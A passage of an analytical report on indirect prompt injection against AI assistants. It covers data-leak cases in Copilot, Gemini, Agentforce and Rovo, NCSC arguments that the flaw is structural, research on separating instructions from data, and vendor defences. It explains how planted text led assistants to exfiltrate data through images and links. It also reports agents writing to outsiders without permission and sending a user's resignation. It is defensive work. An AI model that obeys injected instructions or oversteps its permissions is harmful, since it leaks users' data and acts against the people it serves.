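How an attacker gets in depends on what the product reads. Salesforce's customers want strangers to fill in the form, and Google's customers want people outside the company to be able to send invitations. Varonis's rule of thumb is that anything the model can read may become an instruction, and the cases in the table are consistent with it.

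The ways data can leave vary even more, and some are hard to predict from the assistant alone. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports a February 2026 PromptArmor study of assistants that work inside chat apps. Many chat apps fetch the page behind a link to show a preview, so a link in an assistant's answer can leak data before anyone clicks it. PromptArmor found the problem in Microsoft Teams with assistants made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them, and in Slack with certain bots. An assistant that is safe on a web page may therefore leak data when a company adds it, unchanged, to a chat channel.

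Varonis concludes from SearchLeak that Willison's third condition, the ability to communicate externally, is not always necessary, because Copilot itself could not reach the internet. That depends mostly on where one draws the boundary. The condition still holds for the system as a whole, since the browser and Bing could reach the internet and both acted on what Copilot wrote. But an administrator who asks a vendor only whether the model has internet access could be told no and wrongly conclude that data can't get out.

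### Whether the fixes removed the cause

Most of the known fixes blocked one route of attack. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses stops the data from leaving but doesn't stop Agentforce from following instructions in a web form. Atlassian's fix for RovoBlast prevents a link from starting instructions by itself, but a file could still start them a month later if PromptArmor's account was correct.

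Microsoft 365 Copilot provides the clearest evidence, because researchers broke it twice. After EchoLeak, Microsoft blocked the links and images that Aim had used. A year later, Varonis's SearchLeak attack used a new way in and a new way around the filter. It then got data out in nearly the same way as EchoLeak, through an image that loaded automatically and a trusted Microsoft service that passed the request on. SearchLeak would have failed at that step if Microsoft had removed every trusted service that fetches outside addresses. Varonis now advises companies to check their own lists for such services.

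GeminiJack may be an exception. Noma writes that Google's fix dealt with the core problem, the confusion of instructions with content when the software processes retrieved text. That would be a more fundamental fix than any of the others. However, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. The calendar attack that followed in January doesn't refute Noma's claim, because Miggo reported it in the Gemini assistant, not in Gemini Enterprise.

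Even narrow fixes took a long time in several of these cases. Google took five or six months and Atlassian eight, and during that time their customers would not have known there was anything to watch for.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A less alarming reading of the same list is that these were ordinary software mistakes. Salesforce let a domain expire, Microsoft cleaned up its assistant's answers too late, and Atlassian ran text from a link without asking the user. Web developers made mistakes like these long before language models existed, and they know how to correct them. Varonis calls two of the three weaknesses in SearchLeak classic web bugs, one of them of a type more than ten years old. On this view, vendors connected assistants to company data before checking the surrounding software properly, and the leaks should become rarer as vendors apply the known fixes.

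This reading has considerable merit, because each leak required a conventional mistake or a careless design choice, and correcting it stopped that leak. It fits the link attacks best. Nobody needs an assistant to follow instructions in a link without asking, so Atlassian could remove that behaviour and lose almost no useful function.

It fits the web form and the shared document less well. An assistant that ignored customer enquiries would be useless to a sales team, so Salesforce can't block that route in as Atlassian blocked its own. It has to let the text in and rely on the model to resist malicious instructions, or on controls that stop data from leaving. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SC Media that GeminiJack was "not just a vendor specific bug" but a broader architectural risk, in which models treat untrusted content as instructions and act on it across all the data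 they can reach.

Varonis makes a related argument about SearchLeak. All three weaknesses were necessary, but the old web bugs were useless to an attacker until the injection made it possible to put a chosen image address into Copilot's answer. Strictly, this doesn't settle what caused the leak, since removing any one of the three would have prevented it. Comparing the cases helps more. In every case, a model acts on an outsider's text. The web bugs differ each time, and the calendar attack apparently needed none, because Gemini is supposed to create events. Willison also treats the cases as a class, and in *ForcedLeak* he calls the Salesforce flaw a classic example of data theft through an image.

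These cases don't show how common the problem is, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Noma, Varonis and PromptArmor don't report how many of their attempts failed or how many products withstood them. The cases also don't show that leaks are inevitable, since vendors closed the individual routes.

Noma, Varonis and PromptArmor all sell products or services to protect against the dangers they describe, and Varonis and PromptArmor end their reports with an invitation to customers. That is a reason to discount the dramatic names and the loose use of "zero-click". It is a weaker reason to doubt the technical findings, because the assistants' makers had an incentive to dispute them but mostly accepted them. Google confirmed Noma's account, Microsoft entered SearchLeak in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Atlassian paid for the report on RovoBlast. PromptArmor's Rovo finding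 has no such confirmation and deserves more caution.

One way to decide between the two readings would be to repeat each attack after the fix and check what the model writes, even if no data gets out. If these were only bugs in the surrounding software, the model's response to the attacker's text would hardly matter once the bugs were fixed. But if the model still writes customers' addresses into an image link that no longer loads, the next forgotten domain or link preview will leak them again. Nobody has published such a test for these six cases. Salesforce describes its own control as working after an injection has succeeded, which suggests that the model in Agentforce would still follow the attacker's instructions. A company spokesperson also told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area", which suggests that the company doesn't see the problem as just an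 expired domain.

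## The view that the flaw cannot be removed from language models

Some security experts think vendors can do little more than close individual attack routes, as they did in Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo, because the weakness comes from how language models work. The most prominent supporter of this view is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. On 8 December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals not to think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, because SQL injection has a complete remedy and he doubts that prompt injection will ever have one.

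### How programmers stopped SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose the furniture maker's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The site's software pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a ready-made command. If a visitor types Novak, the database receives this:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Novak'
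```

The database returns the items that Novak ordered. Another visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The software pastes this into the same place, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. It looks for orders where the customer is x or where the letter a equals itself, which is always true, so the visitor gets every customer's orders.

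A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name belongs:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the name, which is sent separately. It then only compares the name with the entries in the customer column. The visitor's trick now returns no orders, because no customer has that string as a surname. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks or predict their wording.

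This helps only where programmers use it. Malwarebytes, a security company, dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that such attacks still happen 27 years later, though David C says they are now rare on websites.

### Why a prompt has no such placeholder

A developer can put a retrieved email between markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and the warning are tokens in the same sequence as the email. Whether the model follows them depends on its training, whereas the database cannot run the surname as a command. David C makes the same objection to training models to put real instructions first and to detecting injections, because he thinks all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such defences, also concludes that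 they reduce the risk without solving the problem.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) explain in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The word "write" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model also receives each token's position, but a position doesn't prove who wrote the token, and an attacker can type imitation markers. Pant and colleagues compared collections of developers' prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model family, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the user messages.

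Separating instructions from data is also harder for an assistant than for a database because of the work an assistant does. The database never has to understand the surname, but an assistant has to understand an email to summarise it. If the sender asks for figures by Friday, a good summary includes that request, so the model has to understand instructions in the data without carrying them out.

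David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, likewise calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". Willison had reached a similar but more cautious view of current architectures by 2023.

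### What the NCSC advises and predicts

David C wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all safeguards are in place. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" the attack and to prefer suppliers who understand how they reduce it. He is particularly wary of filters for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways. He also advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can use its tools as freely as if they had direct access to them. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so he recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early.

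David C writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of a language model. Ines's company might let the assistant summarise delivery emails but keep it away from price negotiations.

David C bases his forecast on the history of SQL injection. Attackers had known the technique since the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults. Companies are now building generative AI into most applications, and he fears "a similar wave of breaches" if they don't design for prompt injection.

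The forecast is conditional and has no date or number, so it is hard to test. The Copilot, Gemini, Agentforce and Rovo leaks were researchers' demonstrations and are not yet evidence of such a wave. The comparison with SQL injection may also be too hopeful about how the wave would end, because SQL injection breaches declined once programmers adopted a complete fix, and David C doubts that prompt injection will get one.

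The NCSC's later statements are about AI agents in general. The NCSC wrote the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its summary of the guidance, reposted by New Business, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC also says an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

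In August 2026, after AI models had taken unauthorised actions during safety tests, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the centre called that month for oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should supplement the model's own safeguards where they can't tolerate a failure. This advice fits David C's approach of limiting what a fallible model can do, but it is not new evidence on whether the flaw is permanent.

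### From current models to all future ones

David C is more certain about current models than about future ones. He calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and later says there is "a good chance" of this. He has reason to hedge, because the flaw isn't necessarily permanent just because models only predict the next token. A prediction can depend on anything in the input. If software labelled every token with its source, and no attacker could forge the label, a model could respond differently to the same words from Ines and from the supplier while still only predicting the next token. However, the model would have to learn how to use the labels, and learning doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that the database does.

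In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured how well models make this distinction. They inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model that separates the two well carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. None of the models they tested did this well. Better prompts and further training either made little difference or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, but the test gave researchers a way to evaluate attempts to build the distinction into a model.

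ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) is one such attempt. It rotates the embeddings of data and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It takes the numbers in each data embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "write" in an email then enters the model as a different list of numbers from the word "write" in the developer's instructions. The surrounding software decides which text is data, and nothing an attacker types into the email can change that.

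The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples of following instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared each model with a version that had only markers and a written explanation of which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. It also lowered the average success rate of attacks on four benchmarks for indirect prompt injection:

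| Benchmark | Markers only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks unlike the training data | 45% | 36% |

The effect varied between models. Mistral 7B followed only 0.5% of the injections in the BIPIA text tasks, while Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE on the last benchmark. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, was hardly better than markers on average.

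A further experiment suggests that the rotation itself caused the improvement. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the NCSC's view, that a language model can't have any internal distinction between instructions and data.

But ASIDE's distinction between instructions and data is weaker than a database's. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with perfect accuracy using only the numbers in the model's first layer, yet the model still followed some of the injected instructions. The tests also used small models, single exchanges and ready-made attacks, so they don't show how well ASIDE would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

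ASIDE also requires software that can identify in advance which text is data. An email program can treat every message as data. This is harder for a general assistant when Ines asks it to follow the steps in an attached manual, and Zverev and colleagues left such cases for later work.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Pant and colleagues go further than David C and claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. The proof covers the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or store something in memory. They require that these decisions stay the same when someone rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning.

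Pant and colleagues begin by asking how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the numbers have the same distribution for both kinds of text and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time. The distributions clearly overlap for single tokens, since the same word has the same embedding in both kinds of text. For the later layers, where the model has taken the surrounding text into account, they assume that some overlap remains and support this with measurements on one small model.

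Proponents of this view show that untrusted text affects the model's control decisions, as it must if the model is to use that text at all. An attacker can reword a passage in endless ways, but training can cover only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

This is a sound argument against a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every such model can be successfully attacked. At the end of their proof, Pant and colleagues conclude that because training can't guarantee the required behaviour, the behaviour fails, which doesn't follow. Their requirement is also so strict that a model would violate it if rewording an email raised the chance of a leak from one in a billion to two in a billion. In their small experiment, two models refused the harmful requests under all five types of attack, although the wording of their answers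 changed.

The proof also doesn't apply if separate parts of the model process trusted and untrusted text and communicate only through restricted connections, if the design stops untrusted text from reaching the control decisions, or if outside software authorises the actions. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs that provide the necessary separation. Attacks still succeeded against ASIDE, so a model can fall outside the proof and remain vulnerable.

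A different proof concerns software that checks a model's output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if the model can produce any finite text, a checker can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only when the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can always tell correctly whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, for much the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For an undecidable rule, every checker misjudges infinitely many outputs.

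Those errors could still be extremely rare, because the proof sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real products also limit the length of an output, and for any fixed length a perfect checker exists in principle, though it may not be practical to build. Amer and colleagues don't claim that their theorem settles prompt injection. They also show that software can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. Such a ban could cover opening web addresses outside a fixed list.

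Both proofs support David C's distrust of products whose makers claim to stop every attack through training or filtering, but neither supports the claim that no future system can prevent a leak.

### Whether separation would be enough

Some researchers doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant has to judge whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will block genuine refunds, and if it believes them all, it will pay fraudulent ones.

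The proof compares two situations that look identical to the assistant, one with a genuine claim and one with a fraudulent claim. The assistant must pay with the same probability, p, in both, so it wrongly pays the fraudulent claim with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 however well the assistant is trained, because it lacks the information to tell the two situations apart.

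This result depends on claims that the assistant can't verify, and it would apply equally to a person who had to decide from the email alone. A digital signature or a message to the department head would let the assistant tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

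They also tested whether assistants confuse permissions when nobody is attacking. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one task it was allowed to do and to write to an outsider, which it had no permission to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval reduced this to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, so unclear permissions were part of the problem. But even with no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, and an attacker would try harder to make the assistant fail.

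False information can also cause a leak, even if it contains no instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separation as an open problem and notes that malicious data could still corrupt the details of a tool call. Suppose Ines asks her assistant to send new drawings to a supplier, and an attacker's email gives a false address for that supplier. The assistant follows only Ines's instruction and still sends the drawings to the attacker.

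### People are confusable too

Companies employ clerks who can fall for a forged letter, and they manage the risk by limiting what clerks can access, requiring a second signature on large payments and keeping records. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx interprets the NCSC's August advice this way. In a comment that Professional Security published, he compares deploying an agent to taking on a user "who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". Replacing the assistant with a person, or adding a person to approve its actions, would not remove the risk. Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step alone does not amount to responsible oversight.

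The comparison with people is a good reply to anyone who thinks an assistant must be perfect before a company can use it, but David C only wants companies to manage the remaining risk and avoid uses where they can't accept it. The comparison is less convincing as a reason to give an assistant the same access as the employee it serves.

A clerk who reads a supplier's letter usually remembers that the supplier wrote it, and she can phone her manager if something seems odd. Attackers also can't test their attacks on her beforehand, as they can on a widely sold product such as Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC is also concerned that agents may act faster than people can review what they do.

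Assistants are also more likely than human clerks to fall for the same trick, because every customer of a product may be using the same model. Even different models can share a weakness. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested emails that had tricked Claude Sonnet 4.6 into sending a message without the user's permission, unchanged, on three models from OpenAI and Google. The emails worked in 63% to 93% of cases. But a vendor that learns of an attack can change every copy of its assistant at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, while a company has to train its staff person by person.

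## The view that layered guardrails can keep the risk acceptable

The companies that build AI assistants accept much of the NCSC's diagnosis but are more hopeful about its consequences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a web browser with an agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that steady work can keep reducing the risk. It wants people to trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security.

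Other developers take much the same position. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) says that no model is completely immune and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from. In July 2025, Microsoft called it an inherent risk of modern language models, and its *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect that some attacks will succeed.

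None of these statements specifies an acceptable failure rate. In practice, developers decide what is acceptable when they release a product. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that prompt injection was far from solved and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. In the same announcement, it opened its browser extension to more paying customers because its safeguards had improved.

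The case for using several safeguards is that an attack must get past all of them to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter misses one malicious email in ten, the model follows the instructions in one in ten of those that reach it, and a final check misses one in ten of the resulting leaks. If these failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if the emails that get past the filter are also the ones that get past the model and the final check, the success rate is closer to one in ten. Layers therefore help most when they examine different things.

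### Training models to rank instructions

One layer is the model's own training. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed teaching models an order of precedence among the people and programs that give them instructions. Willison explains in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that they wanted a model to consider whether an instruction in untrusted text supports or conflicts with the goals of someone with more authority. They didn't want it to refuse every such instruction, because some are harmless.

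OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, which can include safety policies, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's requests and finally anything that a tool returns, such as an email the assistant fetches. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, if a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to an equation, the model should start factoring it with the student instead.

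OpenAI teaches this order by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In each exercise, a higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it. A short program then checks whether the model's reply obeys the rule.

The exercises are deliberately simple, because a model given complicated rules might rank them correctly and still fail to carry them out. OpenAI also avoided using a second model as the judge, since such judges make mistakes. It tried to exclude shortcuts such as refusing every request, which would make a model safe but useless.

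The trained model, a version of GPT-5 Mini, did better on most tests of ranking and on two tests of prompt injection. The training may have made it worse in other ways. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, although OpenAI lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions".

A ranking is most useful when two instructions clearly conflict. In the hinge example, neither Ines nor the developer forbade images, so the model has to infer that she wouldn't want the one in the supplier's hidden text. This is harder when the attacker's instructions look like part of the task, as they did in the Agentforce attack.

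Developers therefore also train models on injections. Anthropic puts malicious instructions into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even if they sound official or urgent. Google DeepMind trains Gemini on scenarios in which injections try to obtain sensitive information, and teaches it to ignore them and finish the user's task. If an assistant instead stopped at every suspicious email, any outsider could disable it by sending one.

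### Marking untrusted text

Another layer, which Microsoft researchers call spotlighting, changes the untrusted text before the model receives it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, all meant to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from.

The simplest method is delimiting, which puts markers before and after the document. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on it, because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them.

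With datamarking, the software replaces every space in the document with a special character. "Please confirm the delivery date" becomes "Please^confirm^the^delivery^date", and the developer tells the model that text in this form is only data. An attacker gains little by imitating an end marker, because the marking runs through the whole text. The software can also use a character that doesn't occur in normal writing and first remove any copies of it from the incoming document.

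Encoding goes further and rewrites the whole document in a standard code such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read the code, but the document now looks nothing like the developer's instructions. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes with encoded text and GPT-4 handled it well, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. Both datamarking and encoding stopped nearly all the attacks in their tests, but the models they tested are now obsolete, and the attacks were crude attempts to make them print a keyword.

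*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a white paper from Google DeepMind, gives evidence for a different explanation of why marking works. It describes a version for an email assistant that inserts a marker after every eight characters of the sender's name, the subject and the body. Experiments suggested that the markers help mainly by changing how the attacker's key phrases are divided into tokens, which makes the model less likely to react to them, whether or not it identifies the text as coming from outside. The paper says the defence would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages.

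Each explanation may be right about its own version of spotlighting, since datamarking leaves words whole and Google's markers split them. If Google's explanation applies more generally, spotlighting is a weaker form of separation than it appears, because it disrupts certain wordings without teaching the model who is allowed to give it instructions. In either case, ordinary software adds the marks reliably, but the model's response to them is still probabilistic.

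### Classifiers and attacks that read like office mail

A separate classifier can examine untrusted text. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. If Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or take some other precaution, and the organisation's security staff can receive an alert. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that examine the emails and files Gemini uses to answer a question. If only some of the material looks malicious, Gemini can leave that part out and answer from the rest.

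Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by using detections to warn Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, detectors scan whatever a tool returns, such as a page or an email, and if they flag something, the software warns Claude that the content is suspicious. Claude can then check with the user before it acts.

Aim's EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like normal correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026) suggests that the most effective attacks now generally take this form. Early injections were often direct instructions placed on a web page. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers began borrowing from social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences.

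OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a colleague's follow-up about a reorganisation and contains a list of routine tasks. It also claims that the recipient's assistant has permission to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, though OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials. The user in the test had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source that might be relevant, and such a broad request probably helped the attacker.

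Some security firms recommend an "AI firewall", a program between the assistant and the outside world that classifies incoming text as malicious or harmless. OpenAI writes that such programs don't usually catch fully developed attacks. To recognise the reorganisation email as malicious, a classifier would have to determine that the compliance system was fake or that nobody had given the permission. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

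A classifier can instead examine what the assistant is about to do. Before Claude opens a site or enters text into a page, a classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match, according to Anthropic. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar check. The check can work even when an email looks innocent, as the supplier's message about delivery dates may, because sending hinge prices to an unknown server has little to do with Ines's question. It is less reliable when the user's request is vague, because more actions seem to fit the request.

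Microsoft has also studied a detection method called TaskTracker. It examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads, for signs that a document has diverted the model from its task. Microsoft presents TaskTracker as research, whereas customers can already use Prompt Shields.

### Finding attacks before outsiders do

Training and classifiers both need examples of attacks, and developers get many of them by attacking their own products, which is called red teaming. OpenAI has automated part of this work by training a language model to carry out the attacks.

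The attacking model proposes an injection, such as an email to plant in a user's inbox. A simulator then runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection and returns a full record of the agent's actions and written reasoning. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the simulation several times before finalising it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful attacks. OpenAI chose this training method because a serious attack may take tens or even hundreds of steps, and its success becomes clear only at the end.

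In one test, the attacking model wrote an email containing an order to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. It never wrote the reply.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the kinds of attack that still succeed, so that it learns to ignore the planted orders and do what the user asked. The records can also expose gaps in other safeguards, such as monitoring. In December 2025, OpenAI released an agent retrained this way to all Atlas users. The updated agent noticed the resignation email and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

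Google runs a comparable loop for Gemini in its workplace programs. As Gavish describes it, staff collect attacks from their own testers, outside researchers whom Google pays for reports, and public disclosures. Software then generates variants of each attack. Google trains its defences on some variants and keeps others for testing. It then simulates attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with a new defence on and off. Retraining takes time, so Google first responds to an urgent attack by adjusting ordinary rules, for example to block a particular pattern of text.

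Developers disagree about how much of the search for attacks to automate. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. A month later, OpenAI reported that its attacking model had found strategies that were absent from its human testing and from outside reports. Both claims can be true, and Anthropic uses human experts and automated systems together.

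In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, says that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic". He wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

Eriksen is right that retraining gives the model no separate channel for instructions. But OpenAI only claims that it can find attacks before criminals do and make new ones harder to develop. One real advantage is that its attacking model has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. Whether that is enough depends on how often outsiders try attacks that OpenAI has already found and trained against. OpenAI's post gives no figure for this, so it is hard to check the claim that the loop keeps the company ahead.

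### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

All four developers also prepare for injections that get through. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where possible to probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. But it writes that nobody yet knows how to detect injections with certainty. Supporters of layered guardrails therefore use hard rules too, but unlike those who would rely mainly on such rules, they doubt that rules can cover everything an assistant does.

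OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security, to decide where to put these limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The supplier's email is a source, and the ability to load an image from any address is a sink. Here they meet two of the three conditions for a leak, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The analysis helps find the points where untrusted text can lead to a dangerous action.

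OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service agent who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the agent or threaten them, and the agent's employer expects some of them to succeed, so its software caps the refund that any one customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the assistant's position would have.

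The comparison works well for money but less well for confidential data. A refund limit keeps the loss from each successful lie small enough for the company to budget for, but a supplier who gets the hinge prices once has all of them, and Ines's company can't take them back. The nearest equivalent for data is a limit on how much the assistant can read or send for any one task.

The most familiar of these controls is user confirmation. Microsoft points out that Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the employee has to approve and send it. Gemini may ask before it deletes a calendar event, and ChatGPT's browser agent is designed to ask before it buys something or sends an email. Confirmation protects the user only if the software detects the risky action and the user reads the question.

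Asking users too many questions makes the protection worse. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Anthropic has reduced the number of questions in its browser extension. By default, Claude now carries out actions that a classifier approves, although users can go back to approving each one themselves. This replaces a person who may be tired of checking with a program that can also make mistakes, and measurements are needed to show which misses more attacks.

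### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url is a more specific control, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information from the conversation. OpenAI says that attackers who target ChatGPT mostly want it to do this. The company says most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant for the attempts that the model doesn't refuse.

Secrets in a web address would be hard to detect, because an attacker can have the model disguise them. Safe Url therefore checks whether the address was already public, a method OpenAI explained in January 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores public web pages and records their addresses but has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address, software checks whether the crawler has recorded exactly that address. If it has, the address existed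 independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. If it hasn't, the software directs the agent to another site or shows the user a warning first.

In the hinge example, the crawler might already have visited the supplier's server, but an address containing Ines's prices would be new, so Safe Url would not load it without asking. A list of trusted domains gives less protection, because a trusted site can redirect the browser elsewhere or pass the request on, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A check of the complete address should have flagged both attacks, since the stolen data made the address unique.

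The check can't determine whether sending the information would be harmful. On a help page, OpenAI gives the example of a car-search link that reveals the user lives in London. The user may be happy to share that to find a car, so ChatGPT asks. It also asks about every link to a site that has opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI. A company that uses many private or newly created addresses would presumably see more of these questions.

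Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that the company showed little interest at first, added a check in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025. He had found ways around the earlier check, and he calls the current version a significant improvement but "not a silver bullet", because an attacker can still leak small amounts of information through addresses that are already public. The check also covers only web addresses, so it wouldn't have stopped the attack in which Gemini copied private meetings into a calendar entry.

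Rehberger also worries that developers may not use the check everywhere. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. Google may have had a similar problem. Two days after Aim published EchoLeak, Google wrote that the same theft of data through images was "not applicable" to the Gemini app or to Gemini in its workplace programs, because the software doesn't display images from outside addresses. At about the same time, Noma was reporting to Google that Gemini Enterprise, a separate product, leaked company data through an image.

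### Whether the comparison with scams misleads

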